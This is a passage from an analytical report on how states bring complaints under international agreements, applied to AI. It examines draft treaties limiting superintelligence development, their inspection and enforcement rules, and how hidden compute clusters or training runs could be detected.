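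Governments also weigh costs and gains when deciding whom to accuse. Bown and Hoekman (2012), in *Developing Countries and Enforcement of Trade Agreements*, found that WTO members rarely challenge poor countries for breaking their commitments. A victory over a small economy would open only a small market. Bown and Hoekman think this also hurts the poor countries, which gain less from trade agreements when nobody holds them to their commitments.

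The political scientist Christina Davis found that democracies file the most complaints in trade disputes and are also the most frequent defendants. Governments use legal complaints partly to satisfy an industry or legislature that is demanding action, without risking a trade war. This domestic benefit has no obvious counterpart in disarmament, because no industry loses sales when a foreign state hides nerve gas. AI might be closer to trade, since a company that had stopped a profitable project to obey a treaty would have good reason to demand action against a foreign competitor that had not.

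Power probably matters too, although the evidence is weak. In Johns and Pelc's data, Japan's policies lasted an average of 507 days before a challenge, the European Union's 826 days and the United States' 1,079 days. Governments may have been slower to challenge the United States, but the figures omit policies that nobody has challenged.

### When someone else can prosecute

In the European Union, states can leave complaints to an independent prosecutor, the European Commission, which is the Union's executive. The Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking Union law. Under Article 259 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any member state can do the same. It must first bring the matter to the Commission, which hears both sides and has three months to give an opinion. The complaining state can then go to court even if the Commission disagrees,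 and it need not show that the breach affects it.

By the end of January 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union had given judgment in only six cases between member states in more than 60 years. They concerned British fishing rules, Spanish wine exports, voting in Gibraltar, Slovakia's refusal to admit Hungary's president, a German road toll and the border between Slovenia and Croatia. In each, the complainant was pursuing its own grievance. In 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over a coal mine near their border, and they settled the next year. By comparison, the Court's *Annual Report 2025* counts 200 new actions against member states from 2021 to 2025. It does not separate the Commission's cases from those of member states, but the Commission must have brought nearly all of them.

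EU member states may seldom complain about each other because they can rely on the European Commission to act for them, as Maastricht University's *“Member State v Member State” and other peculiarities of EU Law* suggests. The Commission can also take over a case that a member state brings to it. *The Enemy Within?* (Íñiguez, 2022) explains that the strongest complaints therefore reach the Court under the Commission's name. Those left to the member states are often political quarrels that the Commission prefers to avoid. A complaint procedure can therefore be useful even if states rarely bring cases against each other, provided that governments pass good cases to a body better placed to pursue them. The International Atomic Energy Agency plays a similar role when governments give it intelligence instead of making public accusations.

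The arrangement works less well when the Commission is reluctant to bring cases. From 2010 Hungary's government, and later Poland's, weakened the independence of its country's courts, and critics accused the Commission of responding too slowly. In March 2013 the foreign ministers of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland asked the Commission for a new way of protecting the Union's basic values, but their governments did not use their existing right to sue another member state.

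In December 2020 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a resolution telling its government to take Poland to court, but the government never did. Íñiguez argues that such a case could have broken the deadlock, because it needed neither the Commission's approval nor a unanimous vote. That is legally correct, but a Dutch minister who sued Poland would have had to keep negotiating with Polish ministers over budgets, migration and sanctions on Russia, where Poland often had a veto.

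Governments were much more willing to join a case that the Commission had started. When it sued Hungary over a law restricting material about homosexuality, more than a dozen member states intervened on its side in 2023. Twenty-six states had also supported Ukraine's case against Russia in Strasbourg. These cases suggest that the hard part of a complaint is being the first to accuse. Unlike governments reluctant to join WTO cases, the ones that joined here wanted a public judgment and had no private settlement to protect.

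### Friends and rivals

If most governments would rather keep quiet, those that complain may be the ones that already dislike the state they accuse. Formal complaints are too few to test this statistically. The best evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which the UN Human Rights Council examines every UN member's record every four or five years. Other governments each get a few minutes to comment and make recommendations, and the state under review says which recommendations it accepts.

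Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They graded each from 1 to 3 by how much it demanded. Grade 1 covered praise and requests for minimal change, and grade 3 covered demands that the government change its behaviour. States accepted 96 per cent of grade 1 recommendations, 84 per cent of grade 2 and 56 per cent of grade 3.

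Terman and Voeten compared these grades with the political ties between the two governments, such as how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly. The average grade fell by 0.13 for each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) by which two countries' voting was closer. Grades between military allies were also milder, by 0.04 to 0.06. These differences are small on a three-point scale, but they remain after accounting for the countries' human rights records.

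Tunisia's review in 2008 is an example of such mildness. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated the government on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free speech. Less than three years later, Tunisians overthrew their president after 23 years of authoritarian rule.

Friendly states did sometimes make serious criticisms, and these were more likely to be accepted. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 cases in which a state made the most demanding kind of recommendation to a military ally. When recommendations covered the same subject and were equally demanding, states were six percentage points more likely to accept one for each standard deviation by which the critic's voting was closer to their own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. States were also five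 to seven points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers.

Terman and Voeten argue that a government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as propaganda, but a friend has little to gain by criticising and could cause real trouble if ignored. This is plausible, though a friend may also know in advance which requests the other government is ready to grant. Human rights records mattered too. Governments with better records than the state under review made tougher recommendations and had more of them accepted, so the process was not only a contest between blocs.

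The bias also depends on the subject. Using data from the same reviews, Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that states criticise their partners on safer topics and save the issues that threaten a government's power and legitimacy for their adversaries. This challenges the common view that governments always condemn enemies and excuse friends. For most governments, a secret military AI project would probably be one of the most sensitive subjects. On this evidence, one should expect rivals to ask about it, while allies keep to safer topics such as late paperwork.

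According to the University of Chicago's *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, Terman argues in a later book that public shaming is most common where it is least likely to work, and that it can make abuses worse. A government shamed by a foreign enemy can present its critics at home as that enemy's helpers.

None of this measures formal complaints directly. In the Universal Periodic Review, every state is reviewed in turn, whether or not anyone accuses it, and a state risks little by making a recommendation. A formal complaint is much more hostile, so states are probably even less likely to make one against a friend. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to carry it out. An earlier count by UPR Info, the non-profit organisation that collected the data, found that within about two and a half years states had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations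 they accepted and 19 per cent of those they did not.

For a treaty, the most important difference is who decides. In the Universal Periodic Review, the state under review chooses which criticism to accept, so it can ignore its enemies. A court or an expert committee can uphold an enemy's complaint if the evidence supports it, as the European Court of Human Rights did with Ukraine's against Russia. It can also reject a complaint made in bad faith, but only if it can check the facts. Nobody could check them in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons.

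A rival's hostility can even be useful, because it gives the rival a reason to look for breaches and to accept the consequences of complaining about them. A rival that already expects to be an enemy loses little goodwill by making an accusation. Breaches by a state with many friends and no capable rival are more likely to escape complaint. An ally that discovers a breach will probably raise it in private, where the ally may get a better answer, and no count of complaints will include it.

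## What complaint procedures do AI agreements contain or propose?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so no government can formally accuse another of building a forbidden one. Existing AI agreements either deal with other matters or are not binding. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would set such limits. The most detailed complaint procedure is in two drafts connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

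### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that day. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

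The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about how the convention applies must negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. They can also ask the Conference to help them reach a friendly settlement. The convention creates no committee or court to rule on one state's complaint about another. The Verge Today's *Us signs legally enforceable ai treaty* quotes the *Financial Times*, which described the convention's reliance on monitoring as "a relatively weak form of enforcement".

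European governments would often not need such a committee. If one of them used face recognition to find and jail its opponents, another could already take it to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 33 of the older convention. But neither treaty would be much use against a secret superintelligence project. The AI convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* similarly describes existing AI agreements as too narrow, too exclusive or lacking any means of enforcement.

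President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, so it is not an agreement between states. The companies promised to monitor their models internally, set up teams to verify the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have independent board members oversee it all, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year.

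Nothing in the accord legally compels the signers to do anything, as *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out in Homeland Security Newswire, written by someone who has negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government. The signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. A foreign government could protest if it thought one of the companies had broken its word, but the company made no promise to that government.

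The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, with talks planned for November 2026. The channel could serve the same purpose as the clarification step in a complaint procedure, since one government could ask the other to explain an incident. But only the two governments take part, so no third party would judge the answer. Twenty other countries and the European Union have gone further, calling for AI to be kept under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The Indian Express notes that the United States, China and India did not sign that call.

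The proposed "Manchester Compact" is less developed. Britain plans to seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could eventually include a way of handling complaints, but the compact is still only an aim for future talks.

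In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. It presented the organisation as a way to share technology and coordinate policies and standards, rather than to judge members' conduct. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, argues that China wants to lead a coalition of emerging economies as their supplier of AI models. If so, China has little reason to give those countries a procedure for filing complaints against it.

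Governments are far from agreeing on binding rules even for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision and are a narrower subject than AI as a whole. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, and nearly 100 wanted to adopt binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the talks required every country's agreement. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the countries gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which may be optional.

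### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal states the belief behind both drafts, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods. The first draft accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It appears on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a warning that the writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

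The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025 and revised the text to put the United States and China in charge. A conference version followed in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026).

Both drafts forbid superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A complainant could hardly prove that an unfinished system would meet that definition, so the drafts also set limits that are easier to check:

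- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that measure the size of a training run.
- Governments must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they begin.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. This would greatly help a complainant, who would have to show that a training run was too large, but not what the finished system could do or what its makers intended. The Genocide Convention is much harder to apply in this respect, because the judges in the Myanmar case had to infer what the army intended.

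The assumption would also apply to people who had no such aim. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Under the treaty, a company that trained another such model to translate documents would be assumed to be working on a weapon against humanity. The drafts partly address this by letting the treaty's technical staff approve exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars.

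### From a concern to an inspection

Under Article XI, any party, whether or not it has been harmed, may raise a concern about another party's possible non-compliance or about an "ambiguous" situation. The complaining party notifies the accused state, the head of the technical staff and the Executive Council, a body of member governments. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

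The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five may be too long. They hope the shorter deadline will make governments willing to wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council for help. The Council can share what it already knows, have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed sessions with experts or recommend a solution. The complainant can also request a challenge inspection, for which Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Neither article gives the Council a deadline for deciding.

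Once the Council has called for an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait four and a half days. Until the site opens, officials from another party may watch it and inspect any people or vehicles leaving. The chemical weapons treaty does not allow searches of people, but they make sense for AI because a model is easy to carry. The searches could not begin until the officials reached the site, and they would not stop anyone from sending the files over a network.

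The accused state has some protection too. Both it and the complainant must approve the inspectors, and inspections in any one country are limited to 20 a year unless the Council changes the limit. A government could stall by rejecting every name, which is presumably why the technical staff must keep lists of inspectors the parties have already approved. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, Article XI has no penalty for abusive complaints.

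Under the drafts, a case can also start in several ways without an accusation by a government. A party that discovers an oversized training run on its own territory must report and halt it. A division of the technical staff collects and analyses information, and the Council can propose an inspection based on that analysis alone.

Individuals can report violations to the technical staff, anonymously if they wish. Parties must protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, and offer them and their families asylum. A contract that forbids an employee to report a violation has no force. Punishing a whistleblower is a breach, which the Council can address under Article XI. Scher and colleagues added these protections because nothing in the nuclear treaty stops a government from retaliating against a citizen who informs on it.

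This may be the most useful part of the drafts. An engineer who reports a hidden data centre does not have a government's diplomatic worries, and the drafts include measures meant to reduce the engineer's own fears. However, a promise of asylum only helps people who can leave the country.

Governments may also contribute their own intelligence, including signals intelligence and information obtained by "cyber" means. The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, excludes information from spies. Allowing more kinds of evidence would help to find a project that produces no explosion for a monitoring station to detect. But an accused state could more easily dismiss evidence that its rival had obtained by hacking, and the Council might struggle to check it.

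### What the Council can do about a violation

If the Council determines that a party has broken the treaty, Article XI lets it require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Making a state give up hardware goes well beyond what most treaty bodies can order. Article XI does not send disputes to any court, so the drafts would not give the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction over them.

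Article XII defines Protective Actions, which include seizing chips, sabotaging AI development with cyberattacks and using military force to destroy AI hardware. The article's justification is that developing superintelligence anywhere "would be a threat to all Parties".

The clause would also support a complaint by a state that had suffered no particular harm. In the torture and genocide cases, the ICJ had to infer from each convention's purpose that the parties had a common interest in compliance. A court or council applying this treaty could find that interest stated in the text. The drafters had a different purpose, though, since they go on to invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and to say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

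Any party may take necessary and proportionate action, including force, without the Council's permission if there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. Outside emergencies, it should first try other measures. The drafts list trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council as examples, but not the treaty's own complaint procedure.

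This is a serious weakness, because Article I gives avoiding unnecessary Protective Actions as the reason for the dispute procedure. The two standards of evidence are also very close, although "credible information" allows the Council to order a visit to a data centre and "credible evidence" allows a single government to bomb it. A government confident in its own intelligence would have little reason to wait five days for an explanation. The drafters could easily fix this by requiring a party to raise its concern under Article XI first, unless the danger was imminent.

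The treaty does limit the use of force in other ways. A party that acts must publish a statement explaining its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the danger as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a party whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. Any party may also complain about the misuse of Protective Actions, such as an unjustified attack on a legal data centre, through the same procedure it would use to complain about an illegal one.

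Scher and colleagues argue that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated, and that stating it makes deterrence stronger and abuse easier to define. They cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. However, the legality of those strikes is disputed, and they caused inspectors to lose much of their knowledge of Iran's uranium.

The legal basis would be doubtful here too, because Article 103 makes the Charter's limits on force prevail over any other treaty. Parties might argue that they had consented in advance to force against them. But both drafts also authorise Protective Actions against states that never joined, and that argument could not apply to them.

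Greece and North Korea both responded to accusations by announcing that they would leave the treaties concerned. The AI drafts make leaving difficult. A state leaving MIRI's treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters under supervision. It would remain exposed to Protective Actions after it left. These terms would deter a state from leaving to escape a complaint, but might also deter it from joining.

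### Fifteen governments or two

The two drafts differ most in who decides.

| | Draft published with the book | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with others possibly added later |
| Votes needed to order an inspection | A majority of the Council | All members |
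| Votes needed to find a violation | A majority | All members |
| Role of the other parties | An annual conference sets policy, elects Council members and considers compliance matters | A review conference every three years |
| Information about declared training runs | The agency tells all parties if it finds a violation | The technical staff pass everything to the United States and China |
| Changes to the treaty's main text | Every party can block them | The Council decides |

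Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the chemical weapons treaty. Under that treaty, an inspection proceeds unless the council votes to stop it, but both drafts reverse this rule. With a council of 15, the treaty's rule would require 12 votes to stop an inspection, so four members could let one go ahead by not voting. Under the book's draft, eight members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under the later draft, both the United States and China must agree.

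Neither draft bars the accuser or the accused from voting, although the chemical weapons treaty does so when its council considers stopping an inspection. In the book's draft, letting them vote changes the count by one or two votes, and no country has a veto, so a majority could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre against that government's wishes. In the later draft, the United States or China could stop an inspection of its own sites.

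Scher and colleagues say the smaller council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that the United States and China lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that a small group can act quickly. Each country would also do its own verification, because neither would trust anyone else's. This is a reasonable account of what might persuade the two governments to sign.

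It fits less well with the board that oversees nuclear inspections, which the same report gives as the precedent for the Executive Council. That board decides by simple majority, and could not have reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 if Russia and China had been able to block the decision.

The later draft leaves the other parties the right to complain but gives them less information on which to base a complaint. Suppose that Brazil joins and suspects an American laboratory of exceeding the limits. It could raise its concern and get a reply within five days, but it would have no right to the declarations, monitoring data and inspection results that the technical staff send to the United States and China. It would need its own intelligence or a whistleblower. The Council may invite selected countries to closed discussions and show them sensitive material, but the United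 States and China would choose the countries.

A similar problem arises when the complaint is about the procedure for approving training runs. In the later draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A company in France might suspect that an American inspector had refused in order to protect an American competitor. France could raise this under Article XI, which allows any concern about how the treaty works, but the American and Chinese governments would decide the complaint. In the book's draft, a request counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, and a party can appeal to the Council against long delays.

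Middle-sized countries would therefore probably prefer the book's draft. The United States and China would probably prefer the later one, if they accepted either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist and propose building up to it in stages. Browne sees no prospect of the United States and China reaching an arms control agreement on powerful AI, because China would regard it as containment.

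### Proposals that rely less on complaints

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves most of these questions open. It would suspend dangerous AI development worldwide by limiting the computing power used for training. Its parties would share information about risks and hold later talks to create an enforcement body. A party could tell the others about a suspected breach, but until those talks succeeded, no body would exist to decide whether a breach had occurred.

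Postponing the enforcement body might make the treaty easier to sign, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger, since its parties are still arguing about how to verify it. An AI treaty's negotiators would probably have the most influence over reluctant governments before those governments got what they wanted from the deal.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow AI development to continue under supervision. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch organisation behind the proposal, names loss of control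 over AI as one such risk in its announcement, *new ai safety treaty paper out*.

Here the experts' assessment triggers the pause, so no government has to accuse another first. This would avoid much of the free-riding that delays complaints. The institutes could also act when a system turned out to be dangerous but its developer had broken no rule. A complaint about non-compliance would not cover that case.

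But auditors can only examine projects they know about, so the network would still need a way to learn of hidden ones. A government that found one first would face the same choice about whether to report it. Most existing AI safety institutes are also part of a national government, so an institute might hesitate to halt its own country's leading company or be too quick to halt a foreign one.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also emphasise checks that do not start with an accusation. They argue that rules can constrain the development and release of the most advanced AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

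A fourth proposal would review governments instead of AI projects. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford University, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China. In a December 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, published in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, he suggests a new international organisation that would set safety standards but send no inspectors into companies. According to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, the organisation would certify countries that had written its standards into law and enforced them, and would encourage its members to trade AI technology only with one another.

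Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich democracies created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists, and banks then avoid doing business with them. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Because the organisation assesses every country and the penalty comes from lost business, no single government has to accuse another and face the consequences.

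This could begin within months, through a declaration at a summit. It would suit the minor breaches that governments have least reason to complain about, such as weak rules on testing. It would work less well against a government that runs a forbidden project itself, because that government could pass and strictly enforce excellent laws for its companies, and earn its certificate, while continuing the project on a military base.

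## Could a review body find out in time that an AI rule had been broken?

A government can complain about a forbidden AI project only if it suspects the project exists, and a complaint achieves little unless inspectors can confirm the suspicion. Both steps are harder for computing than for many of the breaches described so far. Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in other countries, whereas a training run gives off only heat and produces a file.

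How hard a breach is to detect depends on its kind. Other governments have the best chance of noticing a large undeclared data centre and the worst chance of noticing banned research by a small team. Chips missing from a register and oversized training runs at declared sites fall in between.

### Large undeclared data centres

AI chips use a lot of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, so the main clue in satellite images is cooling equipment. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

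To look for AI chips, governments can combine satellite pictures with electricity data, building permits and company documents. Using only public sources, the research group Epoch AI located sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency with better pictures and more staff could probably find many more.

Inspectors could confirm such a suspicion quickly. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone who walks into a large data centre can see at once what it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. Under the MIRI drafts, any undeclared cluster more powerful than 16 H100s is itself a breach, so the inspectors would not have to show what the chips had been doing.

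### Missing chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all of the main processors, three firms make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Under the later MIRI draft, each party would update its register of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

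Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Even an inventory that covered 99.9 per cent of the world's chips would miss about 20,000, enough for 20 clusters of 1,000.

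Sales records and serial numbers could support a complaint that a state cannot account for all its chips. The nuclear case against North Korea began similarly, when samples did not match its declaration. But inspectors could not tell from the records where to look. Chips that reported their own location would help, although Scher and Thiergart think such chips would first need better protection against tampering.

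Governments can practise verification under American export controls before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection of exported chips as established but invasive, and video inspection as relatively established. Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers are still new.

### Oversized runs at declared sites

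From the outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. The MIRI drafts therefore rely on continuous monitoring at declared sites, with inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. The treaty's technical staff could also repeat some of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. If they still could not tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

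*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Governments could start using the non-technical methods with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

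Progress on those problems has been steady but partial. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, concluded that states could become able to verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of what its chips did. Like most technical methods, this one works only at sites that inspectors already know about.

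Until the technology is ready, human inspectors could do much of the checking. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees in AI laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment, and argues that this would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a commercial company, but an army would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors work in its data centres. The later MIRI draft allows for less physical access at sensitive sites.

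### Banned research by small teams

The MIRI drafts also ban research that would greatly reduce the computing power needed to train advanced AI. Such research can be very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to be sure of its results would eventually need more chips.

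Most of the evidence would have to come from people. Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing a research ban, including whistleblower programmes, interviews, resident auditors and international search warrants. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. Governments could also reward informants, as the American financial regulator does when it pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

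Some insiders would probably be willing to speak. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than informing on a secret government project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect, which would leave fewer human witnesses.

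If banned research succeeds, the other breaches also become harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years, and satellites might no longer find it.

### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed during training, so suppose they manage 40 per cent of it. The time needed to reach the drafts' limit of 10^24 FLOP is then:

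time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4)

The table lists these times alongside Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 10 months | Close to the size where it becomes quite difficult |
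| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |

The complaint procedure in the MIRI drafts is too slow for the largest clusters. It allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access. Even if the Executive Council decided immediately, 10,000 chips could complete two forbidden runs in those six days.

Article X of the drafts lets a party request an inspection at once, without waiting for an explanation. If a party did so when a run began on 10,000 chips, and the Council agreed immediately, inspectors could enter when the run was about a third complete. But another government would rarely know when a run had started, and the drafts set no deadline for the Council. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such runs first.

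A government could complain much earlier about a large undeclared site. Putting up a building, connecting it to a power supply and filling it with chips takes months or years, and satellites can observe much of this work. A complaint during construction could bring inspectors in before the first run.

The 1,000-chip cluster may be the most troublesome, because satellites might miss it and it could finish a forbidden run in a month. A 16-chip cluster is harder to find but would need five years, which gives auditors and whistleblowers much more time.

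Scher and colleagues assume a faster but less precise way of calculating, with chips running at 50 per cent of top speed. On those assumptions, the run takes 1.2 days on 10,000 chips, 12 days on 1,000 and two years on 16. Their deadlines for bringing existing clusters under monitoring roughly match these times: one day for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, ten days for those above 1,000, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. This leaves almost no room for delay, and governments have often missed much easier deadlines, such as those for climate reports.

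A review body that acted too late to stop one training run might still be in time to prevent a catastrophe, because the drafters deliberately set the limit low. Training DeepSeek-V3 had already taken three times as much computing power as the limit. A run 100 times larger than the limit would keep 10,000 chips busy for almost ten months. The safety margin shrinks as training methods improve, so a limit that looked cautious in 2025 may not stay cautious for long.

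The low limit also makes verification harder. Baker and colleagues studied how to check the use of thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would do about four times as much computing as the MIRI drafts allow in a single run, so their fairly hopeful conclusions apply to projects larger than the smallest ones the drafts forbid.

Monitors can usually work faster if governments pay for it. Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations several times faster costs roughly that many times more, because monitors have to collect and check declarations more often. They add that saving a few hours helps little if governments then spend days deliberating.

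### Secrets on both sides

The complainant may be unable to show its best evidence. If a government produces an intercepted message, the accused state learns which of its communications are insecure. In North Korea and Iran, nuclear inspectors could rely on their own samples as well as foreign intelligence. AI inspectors could similarly count the chips at an undeclared data centre. A past training run would be harder to prove, since it leaves nothing like the uranium particles found in Tehran. The inspectors would need records made at the time, or witnesses.

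The later MIRI draft makes this problem worse, because the technical staff must share what they receive with both the United States and China. If Japan gave them intelligence about a hidden Chinese site, they would apparently have to pass it to China. The draft also promises to protect confidential information and whistleblowers' identities, but does not explain how to reconcile this with the duty to share. A better rule would keep information about a suspected site from the government that controls it until inspectors were ready to go.

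The accused state also has secrets to protect. A company's chips may hold customers' private data and a model that was very expensive to develop, and a military cluster may hold war plans. Chemical weapons inspectors deal with this through managed access, which limits what they see. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest running agreed tests inside secure hardware that reveals little more than whether the site has complied. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested this kind of technology with the AI company Anthropic, but current versions probably could not withstand a determined government.

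A yes-or-no test result might also fail to settle a serious dispute. If a test suggested a violation, the accused state would probably blame the test, and other governments would want more evidence. Baker and colleagues would give inspectors more access as suspicion grows, up to reading the code themselves, which would expose trade secrets. A state that had followed the rule might accept this to clear its name, but it might also refuse for good commercial reasons, so a review body should be careful about treating every refusal as proof of a violation.

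### How sure should a review body be?

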